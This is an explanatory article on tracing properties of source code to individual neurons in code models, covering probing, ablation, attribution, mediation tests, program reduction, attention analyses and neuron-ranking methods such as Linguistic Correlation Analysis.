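# Tracing input code features to individual neurons in code models

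## What are a code feature, a neuron and a trace between them?

A code model is a neural network trained on source code. Programmers use such models to complete, search, translate and check programs. The network represents a program as many thousands of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which numbers correspond to which properties of the program. Some researchers study individual neurons, each of which is one of these numbers. They look for neurons that respond to a property such as "this token is a string literal", then test whether those neurons affect the model's output. A trace is a link, supported by evidence, from a property of the input to a neuron and from that neuron to the output.

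### One line of Python inside a transformer

Most current code models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. Take this line as the input:

```python
total = math.factorial(n) + 1
```

A Python interpreter uses the rules of the grammar to split the line into ten tokens, including the name `factorial`, the operator `+` and the number `1`. A code model has its own tokenizer, which usually starts from single characters or bytes and merges the sequences that occur most often in a large body of text. The resulting tokens often differ from the interpreter's. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot has no effect on the code's meaning, but the tokenizer then produces a lone dot and a whole `factorial`. In that example, the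 added space changed a model's translation of the program from wrong to right.

Such mismatches are common. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) examined 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and found that at least 50% of punctuation characters lay inside longer tokens with every tokenizer except Gemma's, where the rate was 16.98%. This complicates tracing because a researcher who wants the activation for a closing bracket may find no token that holds the bracket alone. When a tokenizer splits a name into pieces, researchers can average over the pieces, as Troshin and Chirkova (2022) did in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*.

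The model next looks up an embedding for each token, which in a small code model is a vector of 768 numbers. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as a passive channel that holds the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

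A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: each of its heads computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from the positions open to it, and adds the result to the stream. Only through attention can the vector for `factorial` come to depend on the `math` before it. The other part, the MLP or feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. For the Llama family of models, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, write it as

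h = (φ(h̃W₁) ⊗ h̃W₃) · W₂

Here h̃ is the token's vector after attention. The matrices W₁ and W₃ expand it into a larger set of units, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately, ⊗ multiplies the two expanded vectors unit by unit, and W₂ returns the product to the width of the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For example, once a code model has processed the line up to the plus sign, it assigns `1` some probability of being the next token.

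The output may be a next token or a verdict on a whole piece of code, depending on the model and how it is used. CodeBERT, a much-studied early code model with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, is an encoder. It reads a finished piece of code, and each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. Its developers trained it on functions in six programming languages, partly by hiding tokens for it to fill in. To use an encoder as a vulnerability detector, for example, engineers train it further on labelled examples and compute the verdict from the vector of a marker token at the start of the sequence. Models that write code, such as CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are decoders. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, and the model produces a program one token at a time. "Affects the output" can therefore mean a changed verdict in one study and a changed next-token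 probability, or a failed unit test, in another.

### Levels of code feature

A code feature is a property of the input program. Such properties attach to pieces of very different size, and this short function has examples of all of them:

```python
def get_item(items, i):
    count = len(items)
    if i < count:
        return items[i]
    return None
```

The simplest code feature is the class of a token, the smallest piece of code. For example, `return` is a keyword and `count` is a name. A standard lexer assigns these labels automatically. Neuron-level tracing in code models takes its vocabulary from *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which used Python's own lexer to sort tokens into names, keywords, strings and numbers.

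The position of a piece of code in the syntax tree describes how it is nested. A parser turns the function into a tree in which `items[i]` sits inside a return statement, which sits inside the `if`, which sits inside the function. The final `return None` is one level further out. Troshin and Chirkova represented each position as a path from the root, so that [1, 2, 1] means first child, then second, then first. They trained classifiers to pick the correct path from the 15 most frequent.

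Semantic properties concern what the values are and where they come from. In the snippet, `count` holds an integer, and the value in the comparison `i < count` comes from the assignment one line earlier. Neither fact is visible in the spelling of `count`. Troshin and Chirkova tested for this kind of information by having a classifier label pairs of tokens as joined by a "comes from" edge, by a "computed from" edge, or not joined. In another task, the classifier had to determine whether a variable was still in scope at the point of use.

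Finally, some features are properties of the whole program, such as its language or whether it contains a vulnerability. For example, if a programmer changes `<` to `<=`, the function tries to read one item past the end of the list. Python stops with an error, but in C the same mistake can expose memory outside the array. A whole-program label has no token of its own, so researchers either average the vectors of all the tokens or use the vector of a single marker token. The label also correlates with many smaller features, so a neuron that responds to Python code may just be responding to `def`.

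Other papers classify code features differently. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) distinguished surface, syntactic, structural and semantic information, with code length as the surface property. *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) uses lexical, syntactic, semantic and structural categories. Its semantic task is to recognise snippets that do the same thing in different ways, and its structural task is to predict cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths run through the code. Both are whole-program properties in the division above. A claim that some neurons are "semantic" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task was used.

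### What counts as a neuron

In the broadest usage, a neuron is one coordinate of a model's internal activations, and its activation is the number it takes on for a given token. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any component. By that definition BERT, an English-language encoder of about CodeBERT's size, has 768 neurons in the output of each layer and 64 in the output of each attention head. Mueller and colleagues use the word just as broadly, for any "basis-aligned" direction, meaning a number that can be read from the network without additional calculation. They concede that using one word for all of these obscures differences between them, because neurons in different places often encode different types of feature.

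Individual studies use much narrower definitions. Sharma and colleagues count 9,984 neurons in CodeBERT. The tables in their February 2024 revision, retitled *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, list 768 neurons in layer 0 and 9,984 (13 × 768) in layers 0 to 12. CodeBERT has 12 layers, so layer 0 must be the embeddings that enter the first of them. All 9,984 neurons are coordinates of the residual stream. Those in layer 0 hold values from before any attention has taken place, so they cannot reflect a token's neighbours. The neurons are also not independent of one another, because each layer adds to the vector left by the previous layer. For example, coordinate 365 after layer 5 carries over much of coordinate 365 after layer 4.

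Kargaran and colleagues mean something else. Their neuron is one unit in the middle of the MLP: one column of W₁ in the formula above, followed by the nonlinear function φ. They call it active when its value exceeds zero. Such a unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights and no counterpart in the next layer. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, include units of the attention part as well as the MLP. They put the total at about 1.5 million neurons for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 million for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger code-writing model. (The percentages in one of their own tables imply about 1.37 million for the smaller model.)

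These choices affect how to read the results. One per cent of the neurons is about 100 coordinates in the CodeBERT study and about 15,000 units in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting an MLP unit to zero removes one contribution to the stream, whereas setting a stream coordinate to zero erases everything the earlier layers added to it. All of these definitions assume that features line up with single coordinates, but a model may also store them as overlapping directions across many neurons, which is called superposition.

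### Three claims in one sentence

In CodeBERT, Sharma and colleagues found that neuron 365 of layer 5 takes large values on many name tokens. It is tempting to call it "the name neuron", but the phrase can stand for any of three claims:

- the code feature predicts the neuron's activation;
- the neuron affects the model's output;
- the code feature affects the output through the neuron.

Researchers test prediction by observation. They need code labelled for the feature, a record of the neuron's activations, and examples that could prove the claim wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict form of the claim for neurons in text models, in which the activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to the set that the description picks out. A "string neuron" fails this test if some string literals don't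 activate it or if a `print` does.

The usual tool here is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a code feature from activations. If a linear probe separates names from numbers, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, and researchers can rank candidate neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Part of a probe's accuracy may come from memorising individual tokens, so researchers also measure selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels. Even a selective probe only establishes a correlation, and Mueller and colleagues point out that a unit can correlate with a concept without having any role in how the model uses it.

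To show that a neuron affects the output, one has to interfere with it. In an ablation the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with zero or with its average and observes what changes. Mueller and colleagues give the general form as the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct next token, and x is the input program. The neuron z has its natural value z₁ in the first run, and the researcher sets it to z₂ in the second. An exact search needs one more run of the model for every neuron, which is slow with a million neurons, and there are far too many possible groups of neurons to search. Ablation is also limited in principle, because a drop in performance shows that the neuron mattered for this input but not which property of the input it carried.

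Attribution is the cheap substitute. It estimates, usually from gradients, how much each neuron contributed to an output. The gradient measures how fast the model's loss (its prediction error) changes as the activation a changes, so that

loss(a = 0) ≈ loss(a) − a · ∂loss/∂a

One forward and one backward pass yield this estimate for all neurons at once. The estimate is not exact because the loss is not a linear function of the activation, so Mueller and colleagues treat gradient methods as local approximations to a causal effect. Yin and colleagues multiply the absolute activation by the absolute gradient and average the product over code in one programming language. Averaging over one language ties the score to a code feature, but a high score for Python does not establish that the Python-specific part of the input acted through the neuron.

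That last claim, known as mediation, requires evidence about the feature, the neuron and the output together, so evidence for the other two claims is not enough. For example, a neuron might take high values on string literals but affect the output only through its values on commas. A probe and an ablation would then both give positive results, even though the neuron has nothing to do with how the model handles strings.

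Huang and colleagues test for mediation by swapping a neuron's activation between inputs. They run the model on a source input s and record the neuron's activation, then run the model on a base input b, changing only that neuron's activation to the recorded value. If the neuron carries the feature, the output should become the one that belongs to s. For example, if the prompt is "The year after Y is" and the recorded activation comes from the same prompt with a different year, the model should answer with the year after that different one. They also require a task that the model solves without error, so that a failed swap is evidence that the neuron does not carry the feature, rather than a sign that the model is bad at the task.

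For code, the source and the base would be two programs that differ in one feature. The function above, once with `i < count` and once with `i <= count`, makes a good pair because the change usually keeps the number of tokens the same, so the positions still match. Suppose a vulnerability detector flags only the faulty version. If it still flags that version after one neuron's value is replaced with its value from the correct version, that neuron alone does not account for the difference. If it no longer flags it, that is some evidence of a trace, at least for this pair.

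Even when a description partly predicts a neuron's activations, the neuron may not mediate the concept described. Huang and colleagues examined 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an English-language model, for which GPT-4 had written descriptions that scored highly on its own measure. The descriptions predicted when the neurons would activate with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. In the swapping tests, the researchers found no evidence that the neurons mediated the concepts at all.

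### Where the term comes from

The word "traceability" came into this literature from research that did not examine neurons. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of studies that delete or alter parts of a program and check how the prediction responds, aiming to improve traceability between code features and model outputs. In one variant, a tool removes pieces of the program as long as the prediction stays the same, and the code that remains is treated as what the prediction depended on. Sharma and colleagues cite 2021 work of this kind by Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, who concluded that code models often rely on a few features and simple syntactic patterns. These methods work without access to the model's internals, so they reveal little about how it stores the information it uses.

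In 2023 Sharma and colleagues extended the idea to the inside of the model, writing of "traceability between neurons and input features". They suggested that if a vulnerability detector bases its verdicts on the wrong signals, an engineer who knew which neurons carry those signals might be able to correct them, but they left that experiment to future work. They matched neurons to token classes using probe weights and lists of the tokens with the highest activations. These matches show which neurons' activations predict a token class, but the study did not test the links from those neurons to the model's output.

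## Why would naming the neuron explain more than naming the layer?

The case for tracing code features to single neurons depends on what two easier kinds of explanation leave out. One finds the part of the program that a prediction depends on, and the other finds the layer of the network that holds a given piece of information. Researchers have learned a good deal about code models from both, without searching through a million neurons.

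### Reducing the program to a few tokens

The program reduction method in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) deletes code from a program. It is based on delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes their software. The tool splits the program into chunks. It tries each chunk alone, then the program with each chunk removed in turn, and continues from any smaller version that gets the same prediction from the model. If none does, it splits the program into smaller chunks. It stops when removing any one remaining token would change the prediction.

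One of their examples is a method from an Android app:

```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState){
  super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
  setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

Code2Vec, an older model that represents a method by the paths through its syntax tree, correctly predicted the name `onCreate` from a method's body. A programmer could give several reasons for that name, such as the call to the parent class's version of the method, or the call to `setContentView`, which Android apps use to put a layout on the screen. The tool reduced the method character by character, rather than token by token, to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and the model still gave the right name a probability of 0.79. The model therefore needed neither `super` nor `setContentView`, since a call to something named `onCreate` was enough.

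Rabin and colleagues repeated this for thousands of programs. On average, the tool removed 62% of the tokens it was free to remove for Code2Vec and 61% for Code2Seq, a related model. For two models that look for wrongly used variables in Python functions, the averages were 94% (a recurrent network) and 89% (a small transformer). The tool could remove about as much without changing the prediction when the prediction was incorrect (65% on average) as when it was correct (63%).

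These results show which tokens are enough for a prediction, but not what the model computes from them. Rabin (2022), in *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models*, used three reduction methods on a single program that Code2Seq had labelled `main`. Deleting characters left a fragment containing the identifier `Main`. Deleting tokens removed that identifier but kept the parameter `args`. Deleting whole branches of the syntax tree left the empty method `void f(String args) { }`. Each fragment is sufficient for the prediction, so none identifies what the model used on the full program.

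Sharma and colleagues also point out that removing tokens can change the attention weights and activations, especially since many models encode each token's position. A model may therefore compute the same prediction differently on the reduced program. Some features also have no tokens to keep. Rabin and colleagues expect their method to be of limited use if a model relies on something like the number of lines. A missing bounds check poses the same difficulty because it is an absence of code.

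### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights seem to offer similar information without any deletions, because the model already calculates them. Rabin and colleagues found considerable overlap between the two methods. Of the tokens that survived reduction, 64% were also among those with the highest attention in Code2Vec, 73% in Code2Seq and 86% in the transformer.

Researchers disagree about whether such weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on English-language tasks. They mainly used recurrent networks, which pass information from word to word, with one attention mechanism on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On a set of film reviews,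 the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance averaged only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high weight, but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. In their view, attention gives one of several possible explanations, so other weights that produce the same result do not refute it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

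Their own test used attention weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. On the task of identifying diabetes patients from hospital discharge notes, the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently, and 0.40 with equal weights for all words. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the deliberately different weights did just as well as the original weights.

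It is uncertain how far this applies to code models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. CodeBERT has 144 attention heads, and every layer after the first works on vectors that already mix information from several tokens.

In a transformer, the weight is also only one of two factors that determine how much a token contributes, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed for BERT and a translation model. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, applied their analysis to CodeBERT. The output of one attention head for token i is

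output(i) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and f(xⱼ) is token j's vector after the head's own matrices have transformed it. If f(xⱼ) is close to zero, the token contributes almost nothing, however large its weight. This happens in practice. On average CodeBERT gives its highest weights to the markers at the start and end of the sequence, but those markers contribute less than identifiers do.

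Saad and Sharma then checked whether the size of the contribution or the weight alone follows the syntax of Python code more closely. For each measure, they selected the pairs of tokens with high values and counted how many shared a parent in the syntax tree. In layer 2, the best head reached 83.4% with the size of the contribution and 54.8% with the weight alone. Most other layers showed the same pattern, but layer 3 reversed it (27.9% against 34%), and their text gives two contradictory results for layer 10.

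Percentages of this kind can mislead. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual cut-off for a "high" weight, 0.3, discards more than 99.5% of all attention values. The heads that score best on the remainder often just attend to the next token, which in code is nearly always a syntactic neighbour. With a cut-off of 0.05, which gave the best balance between precision and recall, no model's attention covered more than about 40% of the syntactic relations in the programs.

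Even a perfect record of contributions would only show where information came from. A token such as `buf` could pass on its spelling, its type or where it was declared, and the size of the contribution does not show which.

### What each layer holds

Probing addresses that question more directly, because the researcher decides in advance which property to look for. Most probing studies of code models work with whole layers. For example, a recent study by Yin and colleagues measured two things at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (64 layers).

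Yin and colleagues tested how well syntax could be predicted from each layer. They took functions from HumanEval-X, a benchmark of the same programming problems in several languages, and labelled each token with its syntax-tree node type, such as a function definition, a `for` statement or a binary operation. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it on held-out examples. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point near layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen, and rose again towards the output. They suggest that the late rise occurs because the model needs exact syntax again when it is about to produce code.

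The other measurement concerned what a function does, regardless of how it looks. For each function s, they averaged the token vectors at layer l into a single vector V(s), and compared two functions by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(a, b) = V(a) · V(b) / (|V(a)| |V(b)|)

Some pairs consisted of a function and a copy with short random strings in place of the variable names. Yin and colleagues ran the benchmark's unit tests on each copy and kept only the ones that passed. Other pairs were solutions to the same problem in two programming languages. For both kinds, similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8–15 of Llama and 31–43 of Qwen. The low points for syntax fall inside these bands. Yin and colleagues call the bands "concept layers" and conclude that the models represent a program's logic there, largely independently of the language.

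That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. Yin and colleagues call their comparison representational similarity analysis, which normally compares the distances within a whole set of inputs, but they calculated only the cosine between matched functions. A high cosine between matched functions means little if unrelated functions also have similar vectors in the middle layers. The syntax result is also limited, because a linear classifier can fail when the information has changed form but is still present. Anand and colleagues criticise probing studies of code models for assuming, without checking, that the encoding is linear.

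### When the layer is enough

Yin and colleagues also used the concept layers for clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, even if they look different. They computed the same cosine for pairs of snippets and classified a pair as a clone if the cosine exceeded a threshold. Some of the pairs were not clones, so this experiment supplies the missing comparison with unrelated code.

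With Llama, the cosine method's F1 score peaked at 0.823 at layer 9. When Yin and colleagues prompted the model to judge whether the snippets were equivalent, it scored 0.684. With Qwen, the peak was about 0.86 at layer 38, against 0.768 for prompting. These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the cosine method, because its threshold was tuned on labelled pairs and the reported score was the best of many layers. Still, both peaks fell inside the bands identified in the earlier measurements, which is evidence that those measurements had detected something real.

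This result is enough for an engineer who wants to search a large codebase for duplicates. The engineer needs to know which layer to take vectors from, but not what each of the layer's thousands of coordinates does, because the search uses all of them together.

In a related experiment, Yin and colleagues used the bands to decide which layers to train. They adapted Llama to summarise Python and Java functions in English, then continued training on Ruby, for which they had less data. Training only the concept layers and the layers above them gave a BLEU-4 score (word overlap with a reference summary) of 16.15 on Ruby, compared with 14.66 when they used the same schedule on a broader set of layers. On PHP, however, the broader set did slightly better. Because they also trained every layer above the concept layers, the experiment does not isolate the concept layers' contribution.

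In both applications, the engineer wants to use whatever a layer contains. Finding out which part of that content the model uses to produce its output is a different problem.

### Two detectors with the same layer

Suppose that a layer of a code model has just two neurons. Neuron h₁ is 1 if the program has a buffer named `buf`, and 0 otherwise. Neuron h₂ is 1 if a bounds check is missing, and 0 otherwise. Two vulnerability detectors use this layer. Detector A outputs 4h₁ − 2 and detector B outputs 4h₂ − 2, and a positive output means "vulnerable". There are four possible kinds of program:

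| Program | h₁ | h₂ | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buf`, check missing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `buf`, check present | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| other name, check missing | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| other name, check present | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Detector B is right every time. Detector A responds only to the name, so it raises a false alarm on the second program and misses the flaw in the third. If the test data contain only the first and last kinds of program, both detectors get perfect scores.

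Layer-level tests can't distinguish the two detectors. The layer is the same in both, so a probe for the buffer's name has 100% accuracy in each, as does a probe for the missing check. Setting the whole layer to zero makes both detectors output −2 for every program. But setting only h₁ to zero for the first program lowers detector A's output from 2 to −2 and leaves detector B's at 2. This difference shows which detector relies on the name and which relies on the missing check.

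An engineer could also have told the detectors apart without looking inside them, by renaming `buf` in the source code and running both again. Program reduction would give a hint too, since the token `buf` would remain after every deletion for detector A. For detector B, no token would represent the missing check, and the remaining fragment would be hard to interpret.

Renaming works well when an engineer already suspects that a particular name affects the model's output. Without a suspect, the engineer can zero each neuron in turn, see which ones change the output, and then investigate what those neurons respond to. Zeroing neurons also leaves the program unchanged.

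### The argument and its premises

Stated generally, the argument for neuron-level tracing has three premises:

1. A model can encode a feature without using it.
2. One layer holds many features.
3. How a model behaves when the input changes depends on which features it uses.

To predict how a model will behave on changed programs, an engineer needs to know both which features a layer contains and which of them the rest of the network uses. If each feature has its own neuron, the engineer can find out which ones are used by interfering with one neuron at a time.

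There is reasonable evidence that models encode information they do not use. In the clone experiment, simple cosine similarity at layer 9 of Llama separated clones from other pairs better than the model's answers did. Part of that gap may come from the prompt's wording or the tuned threshold, but the layer probably held information that the model did not fully use.

Single neurons raise the same problem, as Huang and colleagues showed with neurons in GPT-2 XL. Yin and colleagues also found that switching off neurons chosen only by their activation statistics often did little harm to the model's performance on the matching programming language. Naming a neuron therefore explains no more than probing a layer until someone has tested the neuron's effect on the output.

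A layer almost certainly holds many features. In the early layers of both models that Yin and colleagues studied, node types were easy to predict and similarity across languages was already fairly high, so these layers held at least two kinds of information.

A layer doesn't hold every feature one might look for. Anand and colleagues examined code models with up to 3.7 billion parameters and concluded that their vectors contain too little information to distinguish some identifiers by role, such as a function's name from its parameters. No neuron can be found for an absent feature, so layer probes can help by establishing whether a feature is present before anyone searches for neurons.

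Sharma and colleagues ask whether models that rely on shortcuts never learned the relevant feature, or learned it but don't use it for the task. If the feature is missing, engineers have to change the training, but if it is present and unused, they might be able to correct the model by modifying neurons while it runs. A layer probe can distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't identify which neurons to modify.

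Rabin tested behaviour on changed inputs by replacing variable names with `var`, one variable at a time, and checking whether Code2Vec and Code2Seq still predicted the same method name. Renaming any variable changed about 12% of the predictions on average, while renaming only the variables that program reduction had marked as important changed about 22%. This supports the premise, though only for one task and two older models.

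Rabin's work also weakens the case for naming neurons a little, because Rabin predicted where the models would fail without looking inside them. Naming neurons therefore helps most with features that an engineer cannot easily rename or delete, or would not have thought to test.

The conclusion also depends on each feature having exactly one neuron, which is true by design in the example with two detectors. If ten neurons carried copies of h₁, setting one of them to zero might not change detector A's verdict.

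A more serious difficulty is that a single neuron can mix features. Suppose the layer stores the same information as n₁ = h₁ + h₂ and n₂ = h₁ − h₂. The detectors can compute their old outputs as 2n₁ + 2n₂ − 2 for A and 2n₁ − 2n₂ − 2 for B. For the program with `buf` and no check, n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 0. Setting n₁ to zero changes both outputs to −2, and setting n₂ to zero leaves both at 2. Neither test distinguishes the detectors on that program, even though one relies on the name and the other on the flaw. To remove the name alone, an engineer would have to change both neurons.

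## How are single neurons matched to properties of code?

Researchers usually match a neuron to a code feature in two steps. They rank all the neurons by how closely each one's activation follows a label such as "string literal", then read the tokens that activate the top neurons most strongly. Both steps come from research on English text. Researchers made the earliest matches between neurons and properties of code without ranking, by looking at text coloured according to a neuron's activation.

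### Two early studies

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of a text. One text was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, and the other was the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters long. They looked inside the LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads one character at a time and carries a set of memory cells forward. At each step the network updates each cell c by

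cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

Here g is new content, and f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1. The cell keeps its value while f is close to 1 and i is close to 0. A cell can therefore switch on at an opening quotation mark and stay on until the closing one.

Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character according to a cell's value and looked for patterns. Some cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an `if`. Others grew stronger with deeper indentation. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed until the next line break. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages first and then generalise.

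These examples were found by eye, without a score for how often each cell matched its description. Saletta and Ferretti (2021) introduced such a score in *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*. They turned more than 400,000 Java methods into vectors of 300 or 384 numbers, using each of three existing embedding techniques: Code2Vec, doc2vec (a general technique for text), and ast2vec (which uses words from the syntax tree). For each technique, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They then checked whether any neuron in the middle layer or the two layers after it happened to separate the methods by some property.

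To test whether a neuron tracks a property of code, the researchers chose ten evenly spaced thresholds across the neuron's range of activations. At each threshold, they predicted that a method had the property if the neuron's activation on it was higher, and measured the accuracy of these predictions on a balanced sample. The neuron's score was its best accuracy over the ten thresholds.

The best neuron scored 89% at predicting whether a method's cyclomatic complexity was at least 10, and 91% at predicting whether its name contained "hash". Choosing the best of many neurons and thresholds inflates such figures. But when Saletta and Ferretti repeated the procedure with random labels, the best neuron scored only 52–54%, so the inflation was probably small.

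The scores depended heavily on the embedding. The 91% for "hash" came from Code2Vec vectors, and the best neurons for the other two techniques reached only 71% and 60%. Code2Vec was trained to predict method names, so the information was probably easy to find in the vector before the autoencoder processed it. The scoring rule also works in only one direction, so a neuron that stops activating on complex methods would score low, even though it is as informative as one that activates on them.

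Saletta and Ferretti also searched for interesting neurons without using labels. They picked neurons that stayed at zero for most methods and activated for a few. The methods that most strongly activated one such neuron were all database lookups from a single project. For another neuron, they found no property that the methods shared, even after reading the source code.

Sharma and colleagues cite neither of these studies. In their 2023 version, they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had analysed individual neurons of pretrained source-code models. This is defensible, because the 2021 study examined small autoencoders that took precomputed embeddings as input, and the LSTMs of 2015 were not pretrained for other tasks. But in the 2024 version they claimed "the first neuron-level analysis for source code models", which is too broad, since Saletta and Ferretti had scored individual neurons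 on code in 2021. Sharma describes a neuron-level analysis in the abstract of a later thesis, *Analyzing redundancy in code-trained language models* (2024), without calling it the first.

### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

The main ranking method that Sharma and colleagues used is Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which takes its ranking from the weights of a probe. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed it for recurrent translation and language models. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applies the same idea to pretrained models of text. The procedure has four steps:

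1. Run the model on labelled tokens and record every neuron's activation for every token.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.
3. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights in the probe.
4. Keep the top neurons that together hold a chosen share of the total weight.

The probe learns by minimising

loss = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

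where zᵢ is the vector of activations for token i, lᵢ is the token's label, and θ stands for the probe's weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second pushes unhelpful weights to zero, so that the probe relies on few neurons. The third penalises large weights, which makes the probe share weight among neurons that carry the same information. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties because they expected some properties to depend on a few specialised neurons and others on large groups.

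Suppose a model has four neurons, and the probe's weights for the label STRING are 0.8, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.1. Their absolute values add up to 1.5. The first neuron holds 0.8/1.5, or 53%, of this "weight mass", and the first and third together hold 87%. A researcher who asks for half of the weight mass therefore gets one string neuron, and raising the threshold to 80% adds a second.

To rank neurons for all labels together, Dalvi and colleagues raise the share in small steps and add each neuron to the list as soon as it is selected for any label. Suppose the weights for NUMBER are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The first and second neurons enter the list immediately because they are the top neurons for STRING and NUMBER, respectively. The third enters when the share passes 53%, and the fourth when it passes 60%.

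The absolute value hides a weight's sign. The third neuron's weight for STRING is negative, so a high activation is evidence that the token is *not* a string. The neuron still ranks as the second most important for strings, although its highest activations may all fall on other tokens. The size of a weight also depends on the neuron's scale. A neuron whose activations vary between 0 and 0.1 needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the probe as a neuron whose activations vary between 0 and 10.

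The strengths of the penalties, λ₁ and λ₂, also affect the ranking. Dalvi and colleagues set both to 10⁻⁵ after trying many combinations on English parts of speech, where this choice lowered the probe's accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.4%. Sharma and colleagues used the same values as defaults for code, so it is unclear how much the neurons they identified depend on these values.

### Probeless ranking

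A ranking can also come straight from the activations, without a probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed computing each neuron's average activation q(c) for every class c, and then adding up the differences between all pairs of classes:

r = Σ |q(c) − q(c′)|

They called this method "probeless". It is fast because it requires only averaging and sorting. Here is how it would rank three invented neurons on the four classes that Sharma and colleagues used for Python:

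| Neuron | NAME | KEYWORD | STRING | NUMBER | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Neuron A is the best string neuron, but it ranks last. Neuron C ranks first even though its averages for strings and numbers are identical. The score therefore identifies neurons sensitive to the set of classes as a whole, and a researcher can't tell from a high score which class a neuron belongs to.

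*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that avoids this problem by subtracting the average over all other tokens from the average for one class. If the four classes are equally common, the scores for STRING are 0.80 for neuron A, 0.13 for B and 0.53 for C, so neuron A ranks first. Sharma and colleagues used the original sum. Neither version accounts for how much activations vary within a class, so a neuron's values may overlap heavily between classes even when the averages are far apart.

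### Do the rankings agree?

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for a feature, so a ranking can't be checked directly. Instead, researchers usually train a new classifier on the top neurons and measure its accuracy. Fan and colleagues show that this is unreliable because a classifier can be fairly accurate even with randomly chosen neurons. When they trained one to predict parts of speech from 30 BERT neurons, it was 92% accurate with the top neurons from probeless ranking and 81% accurate with random ones.

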